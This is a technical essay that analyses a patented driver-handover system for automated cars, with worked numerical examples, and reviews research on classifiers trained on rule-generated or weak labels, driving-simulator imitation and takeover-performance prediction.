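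Computing a separate average for each cluster is a sensible way to look for blind spots. It could reveal a group like the recently woken drivers in the earlier example, if the data used for clustering distinguish them from other drivers.

Aragon and Madigan say that the validator may itself follow rules. Its main advantage over the guard is that it works with what happened instead of a forecast. But if both programs judge risk by distance, both will miss any danger that distance doesn't reveal. Suppose a drowsy driver takes over on an empty road and drifts across two lanes. Nothing is near the car, so the validator records a success and confirms the label "driver". The validator also cannot observe what would have happened if the car had made the other choice, which limits how well outcomes can correct the labels.

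### A van cuts in

A car is driving itself at 30 metres per second while the driver plays a game on her phone. A van 50 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 20 metres per second, begins to move into the car's lane. If both keep their speed, they will collide in five seconds, which puts the event in the middle time band.

The guard predicts two paths, one for the driver and one for the automated system. The reaction-time network, trained on the driver's ordinary driving, predicts that she will respond in 1.5 seconds, and her policy predicts that she will then brake at 4 metres per second squared. The car would gain 15 metres on the van while she reacts and another 12.5 while she brakes, so the smallest gap would be 22.5 metres. The automated system has hesitated in the past when someone cut in, so the guard predicts that it will wait one second and brake at only 2 metres per second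 squared, which would leave a gap of 15 metres.

Suppose the guard calculates risk as 10 divided by the smallest gap in metres. That gives 0.44 for the driver and 0.67 for the car. Because the driver usually makes room for merging vehicles, the guard reduces her score by 10%, to 0.40. The guard chooses the driver if her risk is below 0.5 and lower than the car's, so the label is "driver".

By now the network has learned from 200 similar cut-ins, all of which the guard labelled "driver". It gives the driver a score of 0.99, so the car hands over control. But she needs 3.5 seconds to put down the phone, look up and find the brake. In this simplified example, the car holds its speed until then. She brakes as hard as the policy predicted and misses the van by 2.5 metres.

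| | Guard's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Smallest gap | 22.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Risk, after any adjustment for skill | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Label | Driver | Car |

The validator finds a risk ten times as high as the guard predicted and well above the 0.67 predicted for the car, so it changes the label from "driver" to "car". But one new label will hardly change a network that has learned the opposite from 200 others, and the patent does not describe a way to give the correction more influence.

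Allstate's companion patent, *Adaptable on-deployment learning platform for driver analysis output generation*, deals with that problem in a related system, a model that predicts risky moments in a person's driving and adapts to that person. The same inventors' handover patent uses this model to profile the driver. When the model makes a consistent mistake, the system finds the most similar examples in the old training data, replaces them with the new case, and gives the new case extra weight. It measures risk by the lowest time to collision, the time until impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds. In the cut-in above, the lowest time would be 3.5 seconds on the predicted path and 1.1 seconds on the actual one.

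Suppose the car corrects its handover network in the same way. Over the following year, the driver receives control in eight such cut-ins, including this one. In five of them she is watching the road and performs as predicted. In the other three she is on her phone and comes within 2.5 metres of the other vehicle. The average difference between predicted and measured risk is 3 × 3.6 / 8, or 1.35. If no other cluster is above 0.2, this one stands out. The system discards the 200 old labels and retrains the network on the eight real outcomes, five labelled "driver" and three labelled "car".

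The network still cannot detect when she is on the phone, because its inputs are the same in all eight cases: a van at 50 metres, the same predicted paths and a predicted reaction time of 1.5 seconds. The best score it can give is therefore five in eight, or 0.63. If the car hands over at any score above 0.5, it will still give her control while she is playing. With the 0.91 threshold from the first harm table, the car will never give her control, even in the five cases out of eight when she would have coped.

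In this example, a camera that detected the phone would have helped more than a year of corrections, because it would have prevented the problem at the start. The reaction-time network could then have predicted 3.5 seconds, the guard would have calculated a risk of about 4, and the first label would have been "car".

Correction works better when the driver makes the same mistake in every situation that looks the same to the car. Allstate describes an inexperienced driver who accelerates hard whenever someone tries to cut in, so that a general risk model is wrong every time. If the woman in the example had this habit, all eight cut-ins would go badly, all eight labels would become "car", and the retrained network would stop giving her control without anyone having to discover the habit and write a rule about it.

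The companion patent also addresses the harder case, in which the same inputs lead to opposite outcomes because a driver may be drunk on one occasion and sober on another. Its solution is to match the driver's first few seconds of actions to one of the patterns seen before. That can improve a risk estimate for someone who is already driving, but it comes too late for a handover, because the driver's first actions follow the decision to give her control.

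### Whether the network is redundant

Aragon and Madigan acknowledge that the network may be redundant, because the guard may be able to make all the decisions with rules. They include it anyway because the profiles of the driver and the car may contain errors that observed outcomes can reveal, and because the network may cope better with unexpected situations for which the guard has no rules.

The first reason supports the validator more than the network, because engineers could apply the same corrections to the rules. For instance, they could require a larger predicted gap before this driver gets control in a cut-in. The network is more convenient because it can learn hundreds of small corrections for thousands of drivers without anyone writing them down or resolving conflicts between them.

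However, the corrections become hard to inspect. Because the guard still exists after the network has taken over, investigators could run both on the same situations and list every disagreement. If a correction by the validator explains a disagreement, the network has learned what it was supposed to learn. Otherwise, it has either copied the guard badly or extended a correction to a situation where it may not apply.

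The second reason is a much stronger claim and depends on several conditions. First, the network's inputs must contain the fact that makes the new situation different. For example, a police officer might wave traffic onto the hard shoulder to get it past a crash. The guard has no rule for hand signals, and its data represent the officer only as a pedestrian with a predicted path. The network receives largely the same data, so the gesture is missing there too, and training on those inputs could not teach the network what the officer wants.

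The new situation must also resemble the training examples in the features that determine the right answer. A network trained on vans and lorries will probably handle a caravan correctly, even if no rule mentions caravans. The guard probably would too, because its distance rule applies to any object. The network can do better only if its training examples contain a regularity that the rules leave out, such as this driver handling cut-ins worse in dense traffic. It is unclear where such a regularity would come from if the network has only the guard's labels to learn from. A network can sometimes outperform the system that labelled its training data, but that depends on the kind of mistakes that system makes.

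The validator could supply it, but only with outcomes from situations similar enough to the new one. Such outcomes are hard to get for the unforeseen events the inventors have in mind, because those events are usually rare. If the guard falls back on a default such as "car" whenever no rule fits, the network will learn that default. If the guard produces no label, the network has to extrapolate from what it has learned.

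Research on other tasks suggests how such a network may extrapolate. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang et al., 2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's output often drifts towards a constant value. This value is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing any input. For a handover classifier, that would be roughly the share of each label in its training data. If 80% of the labels were "driver", a situation far from the training data would get a score of about 0.80 for the driver, regardless of what was happening on the road. A car with a threshold of 0.5 would hand over control, and one with a threshold of 0.91 would stop.

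Not all networks behave like this. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that some continue the last trend in their training data and produce extreme values, while others settle on a constant. It argues that the constant is in some respects more dangerous, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion. Neither paper studied handovers, so it is uncertain which pattern the patented network would follow, but a score of 0.80 would look unremarkable in a log.

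A careful engineer would therefore add a check for situations too unfamiliar for the network to judge. The check could use the clusters. If the present situation is far from all of them, the car would follow a cautious fixed rule instead of the network. Allstate's companion patent has a similar component, a separate module that compares new inputs with the cases collected on the road and then selects which of two models should assess the risk. The handover patent includes no such check, and its case for the network instead depends on trusting it most in situations the rules don't cover.

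Engineers could test that argument by removing the guard's rules for one type of event, such as roadworks, and leaving roadworks out of the training data. They would then record many simulated drives through roadworks, with both the driver and the automated system in control, and compare the network's choices with a fixed default of slowing down and stopping. The network would be worth including if the needless refusals it avoided would have done more harm than the unsafe takeovers it caused.

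## What a classifier learns from labels made by rules

A classifier whose labels all come from a rule, like the patented network before its first correction, copies only some of the rule's mistakes because of the mathematics of training.

### Why training leads to the rule

The classifier gives each situation a score, *q*. Engineers usually train it with log loss, a penalty that rises steeply for confident wrong predictions. The penalty is −log *q* if the label is "driver" and −log(1 − *q*) if the label is "car". For a score of 0.99, the penalty is 0.01 if the label is "driver" and 4.6 if it is "car". Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average penalty.

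Take all the training examples with the same inputs *x*, and let *s* be the share of them that carry the label "driver". Their average penalty is

*L*(*q*) = −*s* log *q* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *q*)

Let *s* be the share of "driver" labels among examples with the same inputs *x*, and let *q* be the classifier's score for those inputs. The slope of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to *q* is −*s*/*q* + (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero when *q* = *s*, so the best score is the share of "driver" labels. A fixed rule *r*(*x*) always gives the same label for the same inputs, so *s* is either 1 or 0 and the best score is *r*(*x*) itself. This result does not depend on whether the driver could in fact have taken over. If the network is flexible enough, training on more examples labeled by the same rule only brings it closer to that rule.

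Random mistakes have a milder effect. Suppose the labels start out correct and something then flips each of them with probability *e*, whatever the situation. If *p* is the true probability that the driver is ready, the share of "driver" labels becomes

*s* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

As long as *e* is below one half, *s* is above 0.5 exactly when *p* is. A car that hands over at any score above 0.5 therefore makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels, though the network needs more examples to learn them.

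Engineers need to adjust a stricter threshold for the errors, which pull all the scores towards 0.5. With *e* = 0.1, a driver who is certain to be ready scores only 0.90, so a car with the 0.91 threshold from the first harm table would never hand over control. An engineer who knows *e* can restore the original decisions by lowering the threshold to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.91, or about 0.83.

In a blind spot, the error rate *e* is effectively 1, so the formula reverses the answer, and more examples only add more wrong labels. Within a group of situations that the network cannot tell apart, it can still learn the right answer if 40% of the labels are wrong, but it learns the wrong one if more than half are, however good the rule is elsewhere.

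### Ten thousand takeover requests

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car makes 10,000 takeover requests and follows a rule that gives control to drivers who are holding the wheel and looking at the road ahead. In 9,000 requests the driver is ready. In 700 the driver is visibly unready, with closed eyes or a phone in hand, and the car keeps control. In the remaining 300 the driver has just woken up but is holding the wheel and looking ahead, so the car hands over control. The car also keeps control from 200 of the ready drivers, for example because they are checking the next lane through the side window.

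An engineer trains a network on the rule's labels from other drives and then runs it on these 10,000 requests. Its output matches the rule's label in 9,900 of them.

| | Requests | Rule gives control | Network gives control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ready** | 9,000 | 8,800 | 8,770 |
| **Visibly unready** | 700 | 0 | 4 |
| **Just woken up** | 300 | 300 | 294 |

The rule causes 300 unsafe takeovers and the network 298. The rule makes 200 needless refusals and the network 230. With the values from the first harm table, the rule's errors add 28,800 units of harm and the network's add 28,890.

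Most of the 100 disagreements are borderline cases in which the network has learned the rule's boundary slightly wrong. Nothing in the training made the network more likely to disagree with the rule about sleeping drivers. Even if all 100 disagreements had been about them, 200 unsafe takeovers would have remained, because a network that agrees with the rule on 99% of decisions can correct at most 1% of them.

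Engineers normally test a classifier on held-out data, which are examples kept back from training. If the same rule labelled those examples, handing control to a sleeping driver counts as a success. A network that refused all 300 sleepers and otherwise matched the rule would be much better but would score only 97%, so an engineer who chose by score would pick a worse network that matched the rule more closely.

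A cleverer analysis of the same data would not help either. If the 300 drivers had been alert and only resting their eyes, the rule would have been right, but the sensor readings, the labels and the 99% would have been the same. Li and Cai (2026) prove a similar result for a family of simple student models in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They construct two worlds in which imperfect teachers give identical labels for identical inputs. A student trained on one particular teacher's labels is better than that teacher in one world and worse in the other. Without correct labels, any method for telling which is the case will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

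Giving the network a new sensor input makes it possible to correct the rule's mistakes, but training can make that correction only if some of the labels depend on the input. Suppose the network also receives the number of seconds since the driver's eyes were last closed, which the rule ignores. This input would distinguish drivers who woke up three seconds ago from those who have been awake for hours. But if they hold the wheel and look ahead, the rule labels both "driver". The best score is 1 in both cases, so using the new input would not reduce the log loss. In the van example, a camera that detected the phone would have helped because it would have changed the guard's label too.

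### Mistakes that average out

Some of a rule's errors are random rather than blind spots, in the sense that a network trained on the rule's labels cannot predict them from its own inputs. For example, low sun may briefly dazzle the eye tracker, so that the rule refuses a driver who was looking at the road and labels the case "car". A network that works from a second camera will probably still give this driver a high score, because its training data will include many similar-looking drivers whom the rule accepted. But if the network receives the same faulty gaze reading as the rule, it can learn that a missing reading means "car" and repeat the error.

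In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a set of science questions to test whether a classifier can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. They took the internal features that a language model computes for each question and trained simple linear classifiers, the teachers, on only some of them. The student was a linear classifier trained on a teacher's labels. It had all the features, so it could reproduce any teacher exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than its teacher. The researchers then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was only as accurate as the teacher's labels. A student trained on this set was substantially more accurate than its labels.

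They also combined random and systematic errors by randomly flipping some of one teacher's labels. The student was about as good as that teacher had been before the flips. It reproduced the systematic errors but not the random ones, as the formula for *s* predicts.

A short handover rule is close to the worst case here, because nearly all of its mistakes follow patterns that a network can learn. The five yes-or-no facts in the earlier example have only 32 combinations, so a network that receives those facts can copy the whole rule if it is trained on enough examples of each.

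### Students with prior training

The linear classifiers had no information beyond the features they shared with their teachers. In the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, the student had an advantage because it was a much larger language model than its teacher. The researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used the small model as a stand-in for the people. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers.

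Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

In one of their smaller tests, on photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image-recognition network that was right 56.6% of the time. A modern network reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and that of the modern network trained on correct labels, or about 42%.

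With a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student, the recovered share was typically about half on 22 language tasks. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. It was usually around 10% for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

These gains are possible because the large model had already learned a great deal from text before it received any labels. The labels only had to indicate which of its existing abilities the task required. A network for driver cameras could have a similar advantage if engineers first trained it on many hours of video of faces, because it might then already have features that distinguish drowsy people from alert ones. If most drivers who pass the gaze rule are alert, alertness could be the simplest pattern that fits the labels, and the network might refuse to give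 control to the sleeping drivers even though the rule labeled them all "driver".

But gaze fits the labels even better than alertness does, and a good vision network can detect gaze just as easily. Burns and colleagues found that the gain nearly vanishes when the teacher is easy to imitate. When they wrote the teacher's answer into each question so the student could copy it, the recovered share fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

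An extra term in the loss that rewards the student for confident answers, even when they contradict the label, partly counteracted imitation. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical recovered share on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The share reached only about 5% in the test where the question included the teacher's answer. An engineer who used this term for handovers would be assuming that the network's answers are better than the rule's where the two differ, and could not check that assumption against the rule's labels.

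How long the student trains also matters. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it picked up the teacher's errors, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives the same pattern mathematically for small image networks. When data are plentiful, the student corrects some of the teacher's labels early in training, and further training can undo the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels, and traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective.

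In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) use simple models to study how a student can outperform its teacher. In some of these models, the teacher has overfitted its training data, and the student does better because its training favours simple solutions more strongly or favours solutions that suit the task better. In another, the student learns the easy part of the task from the teacher and relies on its earlier training for the hard part. The first explanation doesn't apply to a hand-written rule, which has no training data to overfit. The second could apply, but only to a network with relevant earlier training, and the patent describes none for the network that replaces the guard.

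*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes an experiment with 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks. The experiment measured how similar each student model was to its teacher before training, to test whether similarity predicts how much the student gains from training. Li and Cai cite the work as evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models complement each other, as well as on the teacher's accuracy.

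Li and Cai give an exact formula for this in a simple case, where the student is the best possible fit from a fixed set of features. Measured as average squared error,

student's error = *A* + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent

where *A* is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. The rest of the teacher's error drops out. In one of their examples the teachers have an average error of 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest mistakes are of a kind the student can express. So a more accurate rule is not always the better teacher. One with many scattered errors may do less damage than one with a few tidy ones. The formula covers linear students only, and a deep network that adjusts all its weights can express far more, including almost any blind spot that a person could write down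 in a rule.

### Several rules instead of one

Using many rules with different weaknesses is another way to make consistent errors closer to random. Training on labels that are quick to produce but imperfect is called weak supervision, and *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system for it, built at Stanford. Users write short programs that each label an example or leave it unlabeled. For a task about drug side effects, one program looked for the word "causes" between the names of a chemical and a disease. Snorkel estimates how reliable each program is from how the programs agree and disagree, without any correct answers. It combines their labels into a probability for each example, and a neural network then trains on those probabilities.

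On four tasks that involved finding facts in text, the researchers compared the combined rules with the network that learned from them. They scored both using F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Rules | Combined rules | Network trained on them | Network trained on hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 16 | 33.8 | 54.1 | not tested |
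| Pain in patient records | 24 | 74.9 | 81.4 | not tested |
| Chemicals that cause disease | 33 | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 11 | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

The network trained on the rules' labels beat the combined rules on three of the four tasks, mostly because it found cases that the rules missed. For example, all 33 rules abstained on a sentence about a patient who became weak after receiving magnesium, but the network still found the link. A handover rule has to give an answer every time, so it leaves fewer such gaps for a network to fill. Engineers could let their rules abstain in doubtful cases and leave those cases to the network.

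The other benefit comes from combining the votes. If three handover rules are each wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But rules written for the same camera tend to be wrong about the same drivers. Suppose three rules check gaze, head position and blinking, and all three pass a driver who has just woken up. A fourth rule that rejects anyone whose eyes were closed within the last minute is outvoted three to one.

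Snorkel's method for estimating reliability can make this worse. In an extreme example from Ratner and colleagues, five rules always vote alike and are right half the time, while five others are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent rates the five identical rules as perfect and the five good ones as no better than a coin toss. Snorkel therefore also searches for rules that vote together and corrects for it. But the correction is based on the votes, so it can't detect a mistake that every rule makes. Li and Cai prove the corresponding result for their students, that disagreements between teachers provide no information about an error all of them share.

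A different Snorkel experiment is more promising for handovers. Researchers wrote 18 rules that labeled X-rays by reading the radiologists' written reports, then used those labels to train a network that received only the images. The network could not copy a rule's mistakes about wording, because it never received the words. Given one normal and one abnormal image, it ranked them correctly 72% of the time, compared with 76% for a network trained on hand labels.

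A carmaker could try the same by letting a gaze rule label the situations and training the network on other signals, such as heart rate and grip on the wheel. In the example with 10,000 requests, the rule gives control to 98% of the ready drivers and 30% of the unready ones. If its mistakes have nothing to do with heart rate or grip, the share of "driver" labels among drivers with the same readings is

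*s* = 0.30 + 0.68*p*

This rises with *p*, so the network would rank drivers correctly by how likely they are to be ready, even though the rule that labelled them could not detect sleepers. This condition is hard to meet, because people who have just woken up may well have a slow pulse and a loose grip. If those signs make them recognisable as a group, the network learns to label that group "driver", repeating the rule's error.

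### Cars trained to imitate a rule-based driver

The closest evidence from driving comes from CARLA, a simulator in which researchers train neural networks to imitate a rule-based driver, usually called the expert. The expert receives the exact position and speed of everything in the simulation. The network learns to reproduce the expert's actions, usually from camera images and laser scans. The simulator then records how often the network crashes, which measures its driving separately from how closely it matches the expert.

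*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes PDM-Lite, a widely used expert that works rather like the guard in the Allstate patent. It predicts where other road users will be over the next two seconds, proposes a speed, and stops the car if the predicted paths collide. By default it also slows down for a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked vehicle, even while the student's camera can't see the pedestrian. The researchers changed the settings so that the expert braked later and harder, once the pedestrian was in plain view. Students trained on the new data hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, while the expert's own collision rate with pedestrians didn't change.

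The formula for *s* explains why early braking is hard to learn. If a pedestrian is hiding behind one parked van in 20, then 5% of the images with a parked van are labeled "brake" and the rest are labeled "drive on". The best score for braking on these images is therefore 0.05, and the student drives on even when a pedestrian is there, because the pedestrian who made the expert brake is missing from the student's inputs.

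*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea more widely. The researchers removed anything outside the student's camera view from the expert's inputs, made the expert slow down at night and in heavy rain, and had it leave more room for oncoming cars when turning. They kept the student network and the amount of data the same. On routes of about two kilometres, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1, on a scale where 100 means completing every route without an infraction. On very short routes, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The expert's score on the longer routes stayed at 73, so comparing the two versions' driving scores would not have shown which one produced the better student.

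Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, took away most of the mismatch by giving the student an exact list of the objects around it. On the routes where the expert scores 73, their student scored 74.7, a rare case of a student slightly ahead of its rule-based teacher. On longer routes with more complicated traffic it fell far behind, with 28.6 against 61.6 on a version of the score adjusted for distance. To find out what it had learned, the researchers altered scenes by hand:

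- They moved some roadworks to the opposite lane, and the student still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they removed the traffic cones and left the warning sign, it didn't react at all.
- They placed the car closer to an obstacle than usual. The student planned its normal gentle lane change and would have hit the obstacle, because the expert had nearly always changed lanes in the same way.
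- They turned the car 10 to 15 degrees, as if it had begun to overtake. The student's planned speed jumped although traffic was coming towards it. The expert pulls out only when the road is clear, so in the training data a turned car always meant a clear road.

They also noticed that the expert passes very close to obstacles. The student plans almost the same path, but its small deviations are enough to make the car scrape the obstacle.

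Only this last failure resembles a fault inherited from the expert, and even here the expert didn't crash. The others are shortcuts, patterns that predict the expert's action but aren't the reason for it. PDM-Lite is a good driver, and PlanT 2.0 was trained only on situations that PDM-Lite had handled successfully. The CARLA studies are therefore strong evidence that a student can fail under a good teacher, but much weaker evidence about how many of a bad teacher's errors a student copies.

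*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes a case in which imperfect imitation was useful. The expert chose between four speeds: 29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h. The student model trained to imitate it also drove at speeds in between, and tended to do so in unclear situations, such as when a cyclist might or might not cut in. When a version of the student had to choose the most probable of a fixed set of speeds, collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Using a weighted average of the speeds instead reduced them to 0.83. Blending the expert's distinct speeds had made the student more cautious. A car could similarly slow down before a handover when the classifier's score is middling, but it must eventually either give the driver control or keep it.

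### From driving to handing over

None of these studies trained a classifier on a rule's takeover decisions and counted how many of the rule's errors it reproduced. The derivation still applies to takeovers because it holds for labels of any kind. Any estimate of the effect's size in a real car, with noisy sensors and limited data, would be a guess.

A classifier trained on a rule's labels is likely to learn shortcuts. Suppose the rule requires a hand on the wheel and eyes on the road, and nearly everyone in the training data who grabs the wheel is already looking up. The classifier may learn to rely on the hand alone. It would then give control to a driver who grabbed the wheel while looking down for her glasses, which the rule would not have allowed. The classifier can therefore make new errors as well as copy the rule's. Engineers could look for these errors as Gerstenecker and colleagues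 did, by changing one input at a time and checking whether the decision changes when it should.

The remedy from CARLA probably won't work as well here. In CARLA, the expert had more information than the student, and it became a better teacher when researchers took some away. A handover rule usually has less information than the student could have, perhaps five facts compared with several seconds of video of the driver's face. With fewer facts, the rule would still miss sleeping drivers. Removing information might help in the opposite case, where the rule uses something the network never receives, such as readings from a pressure sensor in the seat.

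Small errors also have time to build up during driving. A student that drifts slightly to one side soon reaches positions that the expert never visited, which Nguyen and colleagues give as one reason for the remaining gap. A handover takes only seconds, so a network trained to imitate a handover rule should copy the rule, including its mistakes, much more closely than the CARLA students copied their expert.

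The biggest difference is in the testing. The driving simulator CARLA can automatically check thousands of times whether a simulated car has hit a simulated pedestrian, but researchers have to put people in the driving seat to find out whether someone who was asleep ten seconds earlier would steer around a lorry.

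## Classifiers trained on how well drivers took over in simulators

In a driving simulator, researchers can hand control to an unready driver without hurting anyone. They distract volunteers while a simulated car drives itself, issue a takeover request and measure what happens. They use these measurements to label each takeover, and a classifier trained on the labels can learn what a gaze rule leaves out. But most takeovers end without a crash, so someone has to decide how slow or how close to a crash a takeover must be to count as bad.

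### A memory game and a sudden request

*Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) combined two simulator experiments at the University of Michigan, with 102 students in the first and 40 in the second. The students sat in a Nissan Versa cab surrounded by screens. While the car drove itself, they played a memory game on a tablet, deciding whether each picture matched one from a few steps earlier. The researchers told them they did not need to watch the road, and offered an extra $20 to the ten best players.

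About 90 seconds into the game, a voice announced the takeover and the automation switched off immediately. The students then had roughly four to seven seconds to deal with roadworks, cyclists, a swerving vehicle or a bend without lane markings. UN Regulation No. 157 normally gives drivers at least ten seconds, so these takeovers were closer to emergencies than to ordinary handovers.

The classifier used 37 features, nearly all of them from the last few seconds before the takeover request. A clip on the ear measured heart rate, and two electrodes on the left foot measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so responds to stress and effort. Four cameras tracked the eyes. Three more features described the situation: whether there was oncoming traffic, whether the driver had to change lanes or stay in lane, and whether the warning was short or long. All the drivers played the same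 kind of game, so the classifier could not rely on readers doing worse than people who watch the road. Du and colleagues suspected that earlier classifiers had benefited from such obvious differences between tasks.

Faults in the simulator and sensors cost the researchers the data of 13 participants, which left 828 takeovers by 129 people. They labelled a takeover "bad" if at least one of these was true:

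- The driver's reaction time was more than two standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean.)
- The car's strongest acceleration, which includes braking and cornering, was more than two standard deviations above the mean.
- In situations that required staying in lane, the car's sideways position varied by more than two standard deviations above the mean.
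- In situations that required a lane change, the logarithm of the lowest time to collision was more than two standard deviations below the mean. (Without the logarithm, the cut-off would have been a negative time.)
- The car hit something.

Under this rule, 109 takeovers counted as bad and 719 as good. The researchers then compared six standard methods, using data from time windows that ranged from the last second before the takeover request to the last 30 seconds. The table gives each method's average over all these windows.

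| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.8% | 63.0% |
| Support vector machine | 79.6% | 58.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 76.0% | 52.3% |
| Discriminant analysis | 72.2% | 53.7% |
| *k*-nearest neighbours | 69.2% | 55.0% |
| Logistic regression | 60.9% | 58.8% |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. The random forest did best with a three-second window, reaching an accuracy of 84.3% and an F1 score of 64.0%.

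### Accuracy when bad takeovers are rare

A program that always answered "good" would have been right in 719 of the 828 cases (86.8%). That is more accurate than the forest, but the program would never catch a bad takeover. Accuracy doesn't reveal this failure because good takeovers outnumber bad ones by almost seven to one.

F1 is harder to inflate in this way. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of bad takeovers that set off an alarm:

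F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Du and colleagues report a precision of 64.5% and a recall of 63.9%. These figures cannot describe the bad takeovers alone, because the accuracy would then have been about 91%. They do fit if the researchers calculated precision and recall for each class and took the average. In that case, the forest's results were approximately these:

| | Forest predicted "good" | Forest predicted "bad" |
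|---|---|---|
| **Good takeover** | 659 | 60 |
| **Bad takeover** | 70 | 39 |

The forest would have caught about 36% of the bad takeovers, and about 60% of its alarms would have been false. Its F1 is still higher than that of the program that always predicts "good", which is about 46% when averaged the same way, so the forest did learn something from the data.

Whether the forest learned enough depends on how much harm a stop does. With the values from the first harm table, where a stop does 10 units of harm, the forest's errors would add 6,840 units, compared with 9,810 for always handing over control and 6,471 for always stopping. Of the drivers the forest passes, 90.4% go on to do well, just short of the 91% needed at these values. On a road where a stop does 30 units of harm, the forest would be the best of the three, adding 6,640 units compared with 7,630 for always handing over and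 20,851 for always stopping. These totals exaggerate the danger because they treat every bad takeover as unsafe, and a slow reaction often does no harm.

A stricter threshold might improve the result, but an engineer could not treat the share of trees voting "good" as the probability of a good takeover. Bad takeovers were rare in the data, so to keep the forest from simply overlooking them, the researchers made the two classes equal in size by deleting 300 good takeovers and generating artificial bad ones similar to the real ones. After this training, an even split of the votes corresponds to an 87% chance of a good takeover in the original data, provided that the votes are otherwise accurate. To apply the 91% threshold, the car would have to wait until about 60% of the trees voted "good".

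The sensors on the driver improved F1 only slightly. A forest that received only the three facts about the situation had an F1 of 61.1%, against 64.0% for the full set of inputs. Its accuracy was also lower, at 75.8%.

### Drivers who grade themselves

After each takeover in the first experiment, the students also rated their own performance from 0 to 100. Du, Tilbury and colleagues (2020) used these ratings as labels in *Predicting Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They split 684 takeovers at the median rating, counted the better-rated half as good, and trained a random forest on much the same signals. Its best accuracy was 70.2%, with an F1 of 70.1%.

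That is lower than 84.3%, but always giving the same answer would be right only about half the time with these labels, so the forest beat that baseline by about 20 percentage points. The two measures are nearly equal because the classes are the same size.

The median split labels half the takeovers bad, even if every student drove well, and a self-rating of 70 could count as good or bad depending on the other students' ratings. The best result needed 36 seconds of data from before the request. With 18 seconds, which the researchers considered more practical, accuracy fell to 67.4%.

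Du and colleagues do not say whether they kept each student's takeovers together when they divided the data for testing. This matters a great deal for self-ratings because some people always give themselves high marks. If such a student appears in both the training and the test data, the forest can use his resting heart rate to identify him and predict a high mark without having learned anything about takeovers. Mean heart rate was one of the three features the researchers kept when they reduced the model to its most important inputs. This doesn't prove that the forest identified individuals, but a test on new students would have ruled it out.

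### DeepTake

*DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) reports much higher accuracies from a smaller experiment at the University of Virginia. Twenty volunteers aged 18 to 30 drove a desktop simulator with a single 30-inch screen, and the researchers could use data from 17 of them. Each volunteer went through 45 events in about an hour while chatting, using a phone, reading or doing arithmetic.

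Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the volunteers looked and their pupil size, and a wearable sensor measured pulse and skin conductance. The simulator supplied the car's speed, its position in the lane, the distance to the hazard, and the angles of the steering wheel and pedals. The researchers added the type of activity and the answers to questionnaires about stress and workload. They fed data from the ten seconds before each request into a small neural network with three hidden layers of 23, 14 and 8 units, and trained a separate copy for each of three predictions.

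| Prediction | Classes | DeepTake's accuracy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The driver presses both takeover buttons before reaching the hazard, or does not | 96% | 92% |
| Time until the buttons are pressed | Low: under 2.6 s; medium: 2.6 to 6.1 s; high: over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| Quality | High: the car moves 3.5 to 7 m sideways; medium: 7 to 10 m; low: under 3.5 m | 83% | 82% |

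The best of the other methods was related to the random forest. DeepTake clearly outperformed it only at predicting takeover time, and DeepTake's accuracy fell to 77% when the researchers divided that time into five classes instead of three.

The definition of takeover quality comes from the scenario. An obstacle blocked the lane, each lane was 3.5 metres wide, and there was little or no other traffic, so the best response was to move over by one lane. Moving further counted as swerving too much, and staying in the lane counted as failing to steer around the obstacle.

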